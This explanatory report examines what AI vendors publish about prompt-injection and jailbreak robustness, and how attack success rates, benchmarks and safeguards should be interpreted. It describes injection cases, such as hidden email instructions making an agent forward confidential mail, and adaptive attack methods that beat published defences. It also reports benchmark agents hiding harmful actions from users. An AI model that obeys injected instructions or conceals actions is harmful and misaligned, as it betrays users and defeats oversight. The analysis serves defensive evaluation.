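# What consumer AI vendors disclose about adversarial robustness, and why it matters

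## The attacks, the documents and why disclosure matters

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. It matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because anyone can type anything into them. It matters more now that many of them also work as agents that open web pages, read email and act for their users, because they then take in text from strangers. Vendors publish claims about how well their assistants withstand attack, but these are scattered over several kinds of document, and much of the evidence comes from the vendors' own tests. To judge a claim, an outsider first has to know which attack it concerns and what the assistant could have done if the attack had worked.

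### Who attacks and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Safeguards are protections that a vendor adds around a model, such as classifiers, which are programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Any harm usually falls on a third person, such as the target of a crime that the model helped to plan, though the jailbreak may also embarrass the vendor.

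In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who hides instructions in content that an assistant will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the assistant against its user. The developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, that he chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger's text runs as a database command. His definition is broader and covers any application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, including a translation app whose user gets it to answer like a pirate. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the version that threatens consumers, in which someone other than the user supplies the text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, they showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to the reader, could steer the Bing chat assistant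 in that reader's browser. They called this indirect prompt injection, a name some vendors still use.

Willison thinks the difference matters because the stakes differ. Writing in March 2024, he considered the commonest risk from jailbreaks to be an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. That judgement ages as models become more capable of helping with something dangerous. His other point has aged better: a defence against one attack may do nothing against the other. A filter trained on jailbreaks looks for requests for forbidden content. A request to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing forbidden, and is wrong only because of who wrote it. (The two do overlap in practice. Attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to get past an AI system that screens for injections.)

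### One email in an inbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail. One message looks like an enquiry from a supplier, but it contains an instruction, visible to the assistant and hidden from the user, to find confidential messages and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it may still give the user a good summary while leaking those messages.

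Vendors use this example themselves. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from November 2025, describes a version with a fake vendor enquiry. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one in which the agent forwards tax documents. OpenAI also described an attack that its automated attacker had found against Atlas, its AI browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

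Products on the market have failed in much the same way. In January, Willison (2026) noted that a single untrusted message had caused Superhuman AI, an email assistant, to leak content when it was asked to summarise recent mail. In August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher got Grok to reveal users' chats and personal information. The vendor had known about the problem since June, but the attack still worked when the news came out.

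Vulnerability to prompt injection is hard to remove because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, argued in December 2025 that the common defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its powers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the risk and impact rather than wait for a fix.

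The impact of an attack depends mostly on the agent's permissions, meaning what it may read or do and when it must first ask the user. The same email can therefore do different amounts of harm. If the assistant can only read the inbox, it can still mislead the user, since the attacker can dictate a false summary. If it can send mail, the attacker can get documents out of the account or, as Greshake and colleagues foresaw, have the assistant spread the attack to other people. If it can also delete mail, it can remove the evidence. An agent that works in the user's own browser, logged in to all their accounts, can do a large part of what the user can do, and OpenAI mentions sending money and deleting files in the cloud.

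In October 2025 Meta proposed a design rule along these lines, which Willison reviewed with approval. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all of them should not run without supervision, such as a human who approves its actions. The inbox assistant has all of them once it can send mail. Willison objected to one detail of Meta's diagram, which marked an agent as "safe" if it reads hostile text and can change things but lacks private data. He thought such an agent could still do harm, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

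A case from June 2026 shows that a chatbot's permissions can matter more than how well its model resists attack. Hackers asked Meta's support chatbot to hand over other people's Instagram accounts, and it did. Willison (2026) observed that Meta had wired the bot into the whole account recovery process, and he doubted that the episode even qualified as prompt injection. The attackers hid no instructions. They typed their requests themselves, as in a jailbreak, but they wanted the bot to take an action, and the victims were other customers. A more cautious model might have refused, but the attack would have failed whatever the model's response if the bot had had no power over account recovery.

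### Where vendors make their claims

Most of the numbers are in system cards, the safety and testing documents that vendors publish with their models. Google calls its version a model card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, is 244 pages long. Researchers, specialist journalists and security staff at companies that might buy the product read these documents. They usually look for the attack success rate on a particular surface, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. A surface is the setting in which an agent works, such as a browser, a desktop, a code editor or a connected email account. Anthropic argues that browsers are especially exposed because every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry instructions, and because the agent can take so many actions there.

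Security posts are shorter and deal with a single threat, and a customer or general reporter can follow them. In their posts about browser agents, Anthropic and OpenAI both explain the attack in plain words before describing the defences, and both admit that the problem is unsolved.

Vendors write launch announcements for the general public and may include very little about adversarial robustness. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its announcement mostly dealt with prompt injection by linking to a July system card for an earlier agent feature. This was Willison's biggest complaint about the launch. The most detailed account he could find was a social media post published a day later by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer.

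Help pages tell existing users how to use a product safely, and this advice is also an indirect claim about robustness. OpenAI gives similar advice at the end of its Atlas post, telling users to stay logged out where possible, check each confirmation request, and avoid broad prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." A vendor that warns against broad prompts is admitting that its defences may fail when people use them.

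A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Its rules have the narrowest audience. Security researchers read them to find out what will earn a payment. Other readers can learn which failures the vendor is willing to treat as flaws, which launch announcements rarely cover.

### The argument from hidden quality

The case for publishing robustness results rests on four premises: a hijacked assistant can harm its user, the user can't tell how robust the assistant is before the harm happens, the vendor has relevant test results, and publishing those results changes what someone does. If any of these is false, disclosure doesn't protect anyone, though it may still be honest and interesting.

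The inbox example shows both the harm and why users can't see it coming, because a robust assistant and a fragile one write the same summary when nobody attacks. Economists have a standard account of markets where buyers can't judge quality. George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars, where only the seller knows whether the car is any good. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the economics prize he shared, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information.

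In his model, some people own cars whose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an owner values a car at x. Other people own no car and value one at 3/2 of x. Buyers value every car more than its owner does, so if both sides had the same information and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell, for an average gain of half a unit per car. But buyers see only the price, p. At that price, owners offer only the cars that are worth p or less to them, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer values the average car at 3/2 × p/2, or 3p/4, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and the average quality falls too, so no cars sell at any price.

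Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used this to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. The argument fits AI assistants less closely, since nobody withdraws a robust assistant from sale because the price is too low. It is likelier that sellers have a reason to supply poor quality because, as Akerlof described at the start of his article, the rewards of good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. Robustness costs money to build and can make an assistant less convenient, for instance when an agent keeps stopping to ask permission. Customers notice these interruptions more readily than the failed attacks, which they don't see.

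Users of AI assistants learn less from experience than Akerlof's motorists do. After a year of driving, a motorist has a fair idea of whether the car is a lemon. A user who has had no trouble with an assistant for a year may only have avoided attackers' attention, and an attacker can hide a successful theft by having the assistant delete the evidence. This weakens one of Akerlof's remedies, brand names, which rely on disappointed customers to stop buying. Guarantees, another remedy, put the risk on the seller, but customers can only claim for losses that someone has noticed and traced to the assistant. Akerlof also mentions licensing, which depends on an outside body that can tell good products from bad.

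Anderson also argued that we should expect problems when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails. He gave the example of cash machines. American banks that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. AI assistants have the same problem, because the vendor controls the defences but the user loses the tax documents if those defences fail.

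### Does the vendor know?

The "market for lemons" model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security products, arguing that sellers are as ignorant as buyers, and proposes a "Market for Silver Bullets" instead. The survey it discusses is weak support for this claim. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. But these companies were judging controls they used, so the finding concerns buyers at least as much as sellers.

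Better support for the objection comes from a 2025 study in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. As Willison recounts, attackers who could adjust their attempts got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers had reported their original results sincerely, but those results meant very little.

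Vendors don't know how robust their products are, but they know far more about it than their customers do. OpenAI's automated attacker, for example, can read the target agent's reasoning traces, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. That difference in knowledge makes disclosure useful. But because the vendor may be wrong, a result alone isn't much use. Outsiders also need to know how the vendor tested, so that they can spot what it missed.

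Paying an outside evaluator does not solve the problem either. Anderson contrasted the American government's old Orange Book scheme, in which the party that relied on a product evaluated it, with European rules under which the vendor paid for the evaluation and so had a motive to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed, kept the European arrangement, and Anderson found it unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

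### Who reads 244 pages?

The most questionable premise in the case for disclosure is that publication changes what anyone does. Very few people will read a system card before giving an assistant access to their email, and those who try will find figures they can't interpret. Disclosure would have almost no effect if it worked only by informing individual consumers.

Other people, including journalists, read these documents on shoppers' behalf. The day after OpenAI published its Atlas post, Beatrice Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* reported the post's main admission in Fortune. It also included outside experts, absent from the post, who doubted that the approach dealt with the underlying problem. In 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* similarly reported on a more favorable system card, in which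 no attack on the browser agent had succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Reporters pass on good numbers as readily as bad ones, and how much the public learns depends on whether reporters ask how the vendor got them.

Researchers can also test what vendors disclose. Stuckey wrote in his post that Atlas would enter a "Watch Mode" on sensitive sites and pause if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and on a bank's website, and both times the agent kept going after he switched to another application. This was a quick trial by one person, and he drew no large conclusion from it. But he could run it only because OpenAI had described the feature precisely enough for someone to notice that it wasn't working.

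Corporate buyers can put pressure on vendors by withholding money. In 2026 VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents of four vendors for readers who buy AI systems for companies, and called the documents "a buyer's only first-party evidence". It used the comparison to write contract terms requiring that the vendor has tested against an attacker that adapts and that someone outside the vendor has tried to break the product. An earlier VentureBeat article reported that procurement teams were starting to ask vendors for numbers, and that the American standards agency NIST had asked for information on securing AI agents. Neither article names a purchase that went differently because of a published figure, so they are evidence that people are asking for information, but not that vendors have lost sales.

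Readers like these can also punish a company for disclosing. Anthropic published the highest prompt injection figure of spring 2026, a 31.5% success rate against its browser agent before safeguards engaged, and its competitors published nothing comparable. A hasty reader would conclude that Anthropic had the weakest product. If enough buyers read that way, vendors have reason to disclose less, and the lemons problem reappears in the market for disclosures. VentureBeat advises treating a surface without a published rate as untested, but this discourages vendors from withholding rates only if buyers follow the advice.

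Not all of these readers want what a consumer needs. A company that builds directly on Anthropic's model gets it without the browser product's safeguards, so it will press for a more robust model and care little about the browser extension. Consumers who use the same model benefit from that pressure. Corporate buyers care much less about a consumer app's default settings and what the app may do without asking the user, so pressure on those has to come from researchers, reporters and regulators.

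## What an attack success rate measures

The 31.5% that Anthropic published for its browser agent, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8, was the share of hijacking attempts that worked. Testers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. At least one attempt worked in 81 of the scenarios, so the success rate would be 63% if counted by scenario. Both figures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 5.

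### Three ways to count

A scenario in these tests consists of a task for the agent, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful action that the attacker wants. Testers usually make many attempts in each scenario and report the results in one of these ways:

- The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.
- The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.
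- The rate at k attempts is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k tries, averaged over the scenarios. If a single try succeeds in a given scenario with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance for that scenario is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When k is 1, the last of these is the same as the rate per attempt, and it rises as k grows. The rate per scenario also tends to rise as testers make more attempts, so it means little unless the vendor discloses the number of attempts. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in the coding test and 3.70% in the browser test, so coding looks safer per attempt. It looks much less safe per scenario, since attackers got through in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. They had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and ten at each browser scenario.

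An attack success rate mostly measures how hard it is to find an attack that works, because each attempt in these tests is usually a new piece of text that somebody is trying out. An attacker who has found a working attack can send it to everybody. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of successful attacks against the models they had originally fooled. For the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to fool in the first place, at least half of the attacks worked again. Real inboxes differ from one another more than reruns of one scenario do, and a vendor may notice a mass mailing and block it. Even so, someone who sends a proven attack to a thousand users of the same assistant could reasonably hope for far more than the five successes that a rate of 0.5% per attempt would suggest.

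An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues' data came from a public competition in which participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The researchers used attempts, which is sensible because people mostly submit what they think has worked, but a vendor that counted submissions would report a rate four times as high from the same contest.

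### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test uses a set of attacks fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker changes its attacks based on how the target responds. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking that a new model hasn't become worse at resisting those attacks, but they are a poor guide to how it will fare against a determined attacker.

The best evidence for this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve defences that Willison described. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, and some train the model on known attacks. Others screen text with a separate filter, or run a hidden check that relies on the attacker not knowing about it. The study mostly kept the benchmarks that the defences' developers had used, but replaced the attacker.

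The study used four kinds of attacker. The first was an algorithm that used the target model's internal workings to calculate which wording changes would help the attack. The second was a language model that proposed attacks and learned from the score each one received. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

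The defences did very badly. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add to the prompt, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rates were 2% and 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew exactly how it worked. In a set of scenarios that the researchers used to compare human and automated attackers, static attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

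Nasr and colleagues explain the gap partly by the way developers build defences. Collections of known attacks are small, and developers often use examples from them when designing or training a defence, so the defence may learn to recognise those examples and little else. In most of machine learning this kind of overfitting is a nuisance, and the system still does reasonably well on inputs that resemble the ones it has seen. An attacker, though, will look for inputs that don't resemble them. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of the security firm Gray Swan makes a related complaint: the harmful behaviours in such benchmarks are fixed in advance too, so a model can do well and still fail at something that nobody thought to include. (His firm runs competitions that are meant to solve this problem, so he has an interest in saying so.)

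The figures above 90% also need careful interpretation. The automated attackers could try each target many times, so their results are closer to rates per scenario than to rates per attempt. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. A filter that stops every amateur but takes an expert a day to defeat would still count as broken. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and their results don't contradict that.

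Some adaptive attackers are much better than others, so knowing that a test was adaptive is not enough to interpret its result. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. In July 2026, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. In its September card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results for a new version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic had also changed its set-up since July, but the old version of Shade reached only 2.68% under the new set-up, so the attacker accounts for most of the difference.

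Anthropic calls the new test highly permissive and doesn't think it reflects what real attackers can do, because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on. That is a fair point, but the old version had the same advantage when it produced the 0.56%. Gray Swan trained the old version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it had not adapted to Opus 5.

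People may no longer be the strongest attackers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A vendor that relied only on human testers would have published a much lower figure for the same model.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

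Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which makes it the closest thing to a common test. Gray Swan built it with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, in which 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models for a share of $40,000.

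That competition had 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through the screen. The harmful action was always close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing message gets it to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers hid the models' names so that a model's reputation wouldn't affect who attacked it.

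Participants had information that a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they got only one turn, so they couldn't keep trying over a long exchange. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on how often a single-turn attack would work, and warn against using them as estimates for real products.

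An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed any sign of it. Gray Swan says that earlier research had mostly ignored concealment, although users tend to see only the final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5% of attempts. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but it hid the action in only about a quarter of cases, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Counting all harmful actions, hidden or not, would reduce the ratio between the two models' rates from 17 to about eight. The published rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed, even though a user whose agent sends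 money to a stranger loses the money either way.

Attack success rates also varied by surface. Across all models, attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool use, 3.13% on computer use and 2.51% on coding, but some models differed greatly from this pattern. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts on computer use, nearly twice its rate on tool use. A single average would mislead someone who wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly to operate a computer.

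To turn the competition into a benchmark, the researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, then ran all 2,679 against every model. Opus 4.5's attack success rate rose from 0.5% in the competition to 2.5% on the benchmark, where the Chinese model Qwen3 VL reached 53%. The models hadn't changed, but the benchmark included only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, while the competition's rates also counted failed attempts.

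The mixture of attacks also affects the result. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are. It will also tend to make the models used in the competition look less robust, because people wrote the attacks against those models. Anthropic gives this as the reason its September card leaves out models that had been targets in recent competitions.

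The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says were chosen because they worked on several models. The attackers adapted to the models they originally targeted, but the attacks Gray Swan collected don't change, so the test is static for a new model. Gray Swan holds new competitions to keep the test current. It also gives participating developers the attacks that worked on their own models, which helps them fix weaknesses but may make later scores on similar attacks look better than they should.

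### Which defences were running

Vendors can reasonably test a model alone or with the safeguards that customers get. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 5 failed in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in what the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, where the probes always run, even when auto mode is off. The raw figure is therefore for a configuration that no Cowork user has, and the zero applies only to people with auto mode on. Anthropic did not publish a browser figure for people who have only the probes.

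Safeguards can change which model is being tested. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the original Shade attacker, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The 9.26% is a fair measure of what a customer would experience in those scenarios, but it is almost no evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks.

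### From one attempt to fifteen

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that a single attack from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that July. Within fifteen attempts, the attacker succeeds 20.0% of the time. If every scenario were equally weak and the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed within fifteen attempts about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15), nearly twice the reported rate.

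The gap can arise because some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose each attempt has a 14.5% chance of success in six of the 28 scenarios and no chance in the other 22. The average success rate for one attempt is 6/28 × 14.5%, or 3.1%, as before. After fifteen independent attempts, an attacker has about a 90% chance of having broken any given weak scenario, so the average is 6/28 × 90%, or about 19%. Further attempts don't raise the average in scenarios that are already broken or can't be broken. For a given single-attempt average, the success rate after fifteen independent attempts is highest when all scenarios are equally easy to break, so 38% is the maximum under this model.

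Six weak scenarios could produce rates of about 3% and 20%, but so could a single very weak one. The attack might succeed 53% of the time in that scenario and 1.25% of the time in each of the others. Only further attempts would distinguish the two cases.

| How weakness is spread over 28 scenarios | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 3.1% in each | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
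| 14.5% in six, none in the rest | 3.1% | 19% | 21% |
| 53% in one, 1.25% in each of the rest | 3.1% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported by Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% | not reported |

If Sol resembles the second row, a persistent attacker soon stops finding new weaknesses, and OpenAI could remove most of the risk by fixing six of them. If it resembles the third, an attacker who keeps trying will keep finding more, and there is no short list to fix. The published figures don't show which row Sol resembles, but a breakdown by scenario could.

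Anthropic's browser test results partly provide such a breakdown. A rate of 3.70% over 1,290 attempts means about 48 successes, all in 11 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in more than 40% of their attempts in those scenarios and in none of their attempts in the other 118. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 scenarios.

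An older result shows what can happen when attackers keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rates would have been about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100, so some scenarios were clearly much tougher than others. The rate still almost doubled between ten attempts and 100, so a vendor that stops testing at fifteen attempts may stop well before the rate levels off.

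### What a zero rules out

On the strength of the zero in the browser test, The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered Opus 5 nearly immune in its own software. Suppose, however, that attacks of this kind would really succeed in a share p of all scenarios. The chance of drawing 129 scenarios at random and seeing no success is (1 − p)^129. This falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out rates above 2.3% and nothing lower. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of scenarios.)

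Dividing three by all 1,290 attempts, ten per scenario, would give a limit of 0.23%. That is too low, because attempts in one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the 48 successes in 11 scenarios show. Ten failed attempts in one scenario are much weaker evidence than one failed attempt in each of ten scenarios.

Even the 2.3% is valid only if the scenarios were a random sample of what people do with browser agents, but Anthropic selected them rather than sampling at random. Some of its choices made the test harsher than real life, because professional attackers wrote the injections and Anthropic kept only the scenarios in which the agent was sure to see one. Another choice probably made the test easier. In the September card, which describes a version with 110 scenarios, Anthropic says that testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on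 newer ones. Anthropic called the test adaptive in July but dropped the word in September. If testers prepared the July attacks in the same way, nobody in that test adjusted an attack to get past Opus 5 and auto mode together.

The 2.3% limit therefore allows for chance in which scenarios were drawn, but not for an attacker who devises a new attack. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had also started with attack success rates near zero. The result is still good news for users, because the same attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so auto mode evidently stops attacks that would otherwise work.

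### Numbers that only look comparable

GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness on OpenAI's test of connectors, which link ChatGPT to a user's other accounts. This implies a failure rate of 3.7%, the same as Opus 5's in the browser test without safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose robustness to indirect prompt injection is 96.23%, a failure rate of 3.77%.

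The tests behind these three scores have very little in common, so the similar results don't show that the models are about equally robust. OpenAI has retired the connectors test because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be informative. Sol's 3.77% comes from attacks by GPT-Red in OpenAI's own test environments, while Opus 5's 3.70% comes from human professionals attacking a browser agent. When Anthropic reported Sol and Opus 5 on the same Gray Swan attacks, the success rates within fifteen attempts were 20.0% for Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5.

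Even the ranking of models from a single vendor can depend on the test. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, which from most expensive to cheapest are Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their failure rates on OpenAI's indirect test as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, Luna is the least robust of the three by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within fifteen attempts, against 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

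A shared benchmark doesn't remove the problem. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol's attack success rate within fifteen attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card. Anthropic used an edition with 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used a newer one with 1,810, including attacks from a second-quarter competition. The newer edition seems harder. When Anthropic moved to a nearly identical edition in September, with 1,804 attacks, Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% and Claude Fable 5's from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had also begun testing with its classifiers on, so some requests went to an older model. That probably didn't cause the increase, because attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered.

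Safeguards may also account for some of the gap between Sol's two results. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which it says "may or may not" have had extra safeguards. OpenAI does not say which safeguards were on when Gray Swan tested Sol for its card, though it says the version of GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison had safeguards enabled. Astra's rate was 8.5% and Sol's was 27.0%, but without knowing how Sol was set up, a reader can't tell how much of that improvement came from the model itself.

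## What vendors publish about prompt injection

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic was the only AI developer publishing detailed numbers on prompt injection. By September, OpenAI was publishing results from an outside test alongside its own. Most other vendors have published less, and much of it is older. The same questions apply to every vendor: which surfaces it tested, who carried out the attacks, whether it gives results with and without safeguards, whether it reports its worse results, and whether outsiders took part.

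The figures go out of date quickly, so each one needs a date. The fullest recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI came out on September 1 and 3, 2026. Anthropic has since replaced the model in its September card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model's card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the topics in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

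### Anthropic, surface by surface

Anthropic's July 24, 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers coding, computer use and browsing. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and human professionals made ten per scenario in the browser tests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. All the models were "thinking", meaning they reasoned before acting.

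| Model | Coding, no safeguards | Coding, probes on | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes on | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13/40) | 0.18% (4/40) | 0.54% (1/14) | 0.25% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) | 0% (0/129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23/40) | 2.09% (15/40) | 7.14% (7/14) | 5.11% (8/14) | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.08% (1/129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 1.46% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) | 0% (0/129) |
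| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) | 29.7% (71/129) | 0% (0/129) |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on every surface. In computer use, the improvement began earlier. According to VentureBeat, in February an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the July test had 14 scenarios. If the tests were similar, the number of scenarios that Shade could break fell from 11 to 7 to 1 in under six months.

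However, the test covers only 14 scenarios. Opus 5's 0.54% represents about 15 successful attempts out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of similar tasks, one failure in 14 would be consistent with weaknesses in up to almost 30% of such tasks, at 95% confidence.

The safeguards also vary in effectiveness. Auto mode stopped all but one of roughly 400 browser attacks that worked on Opus 4.8 without it. The probes alone stopped about 70% of the successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8 but under 30% of those in computer use, and they made almost no difference to Mythos 5 in coding.

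Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers fail independently because the probes inspect incoming content and the classifier inspects what the agent is about to do. That is a reasonable design, but the card gives no browser rate for either layer alone, so readers can't check how independent the layers are. Some attacks might get past both for the same reason. For example, a planted request to send a file to a plausible colleague could look routine both as text and as an action.

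### More capable models can be easier to hijack

In the browser test, attackers succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5 when neither model had safeguards, even though Mythos 5 is the more capable model. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most expensive model is the safest.

The models' ranking depends on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark in the same July card, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four in the browser, was the weakest on this benchmark. One possible explanation is that testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, as Anthropic says they did for the September version, and that these attacks work best on models that resemble it. Another is that Anthropic trained Sonnet 5 differently. The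 published results are consistent with both explanations.
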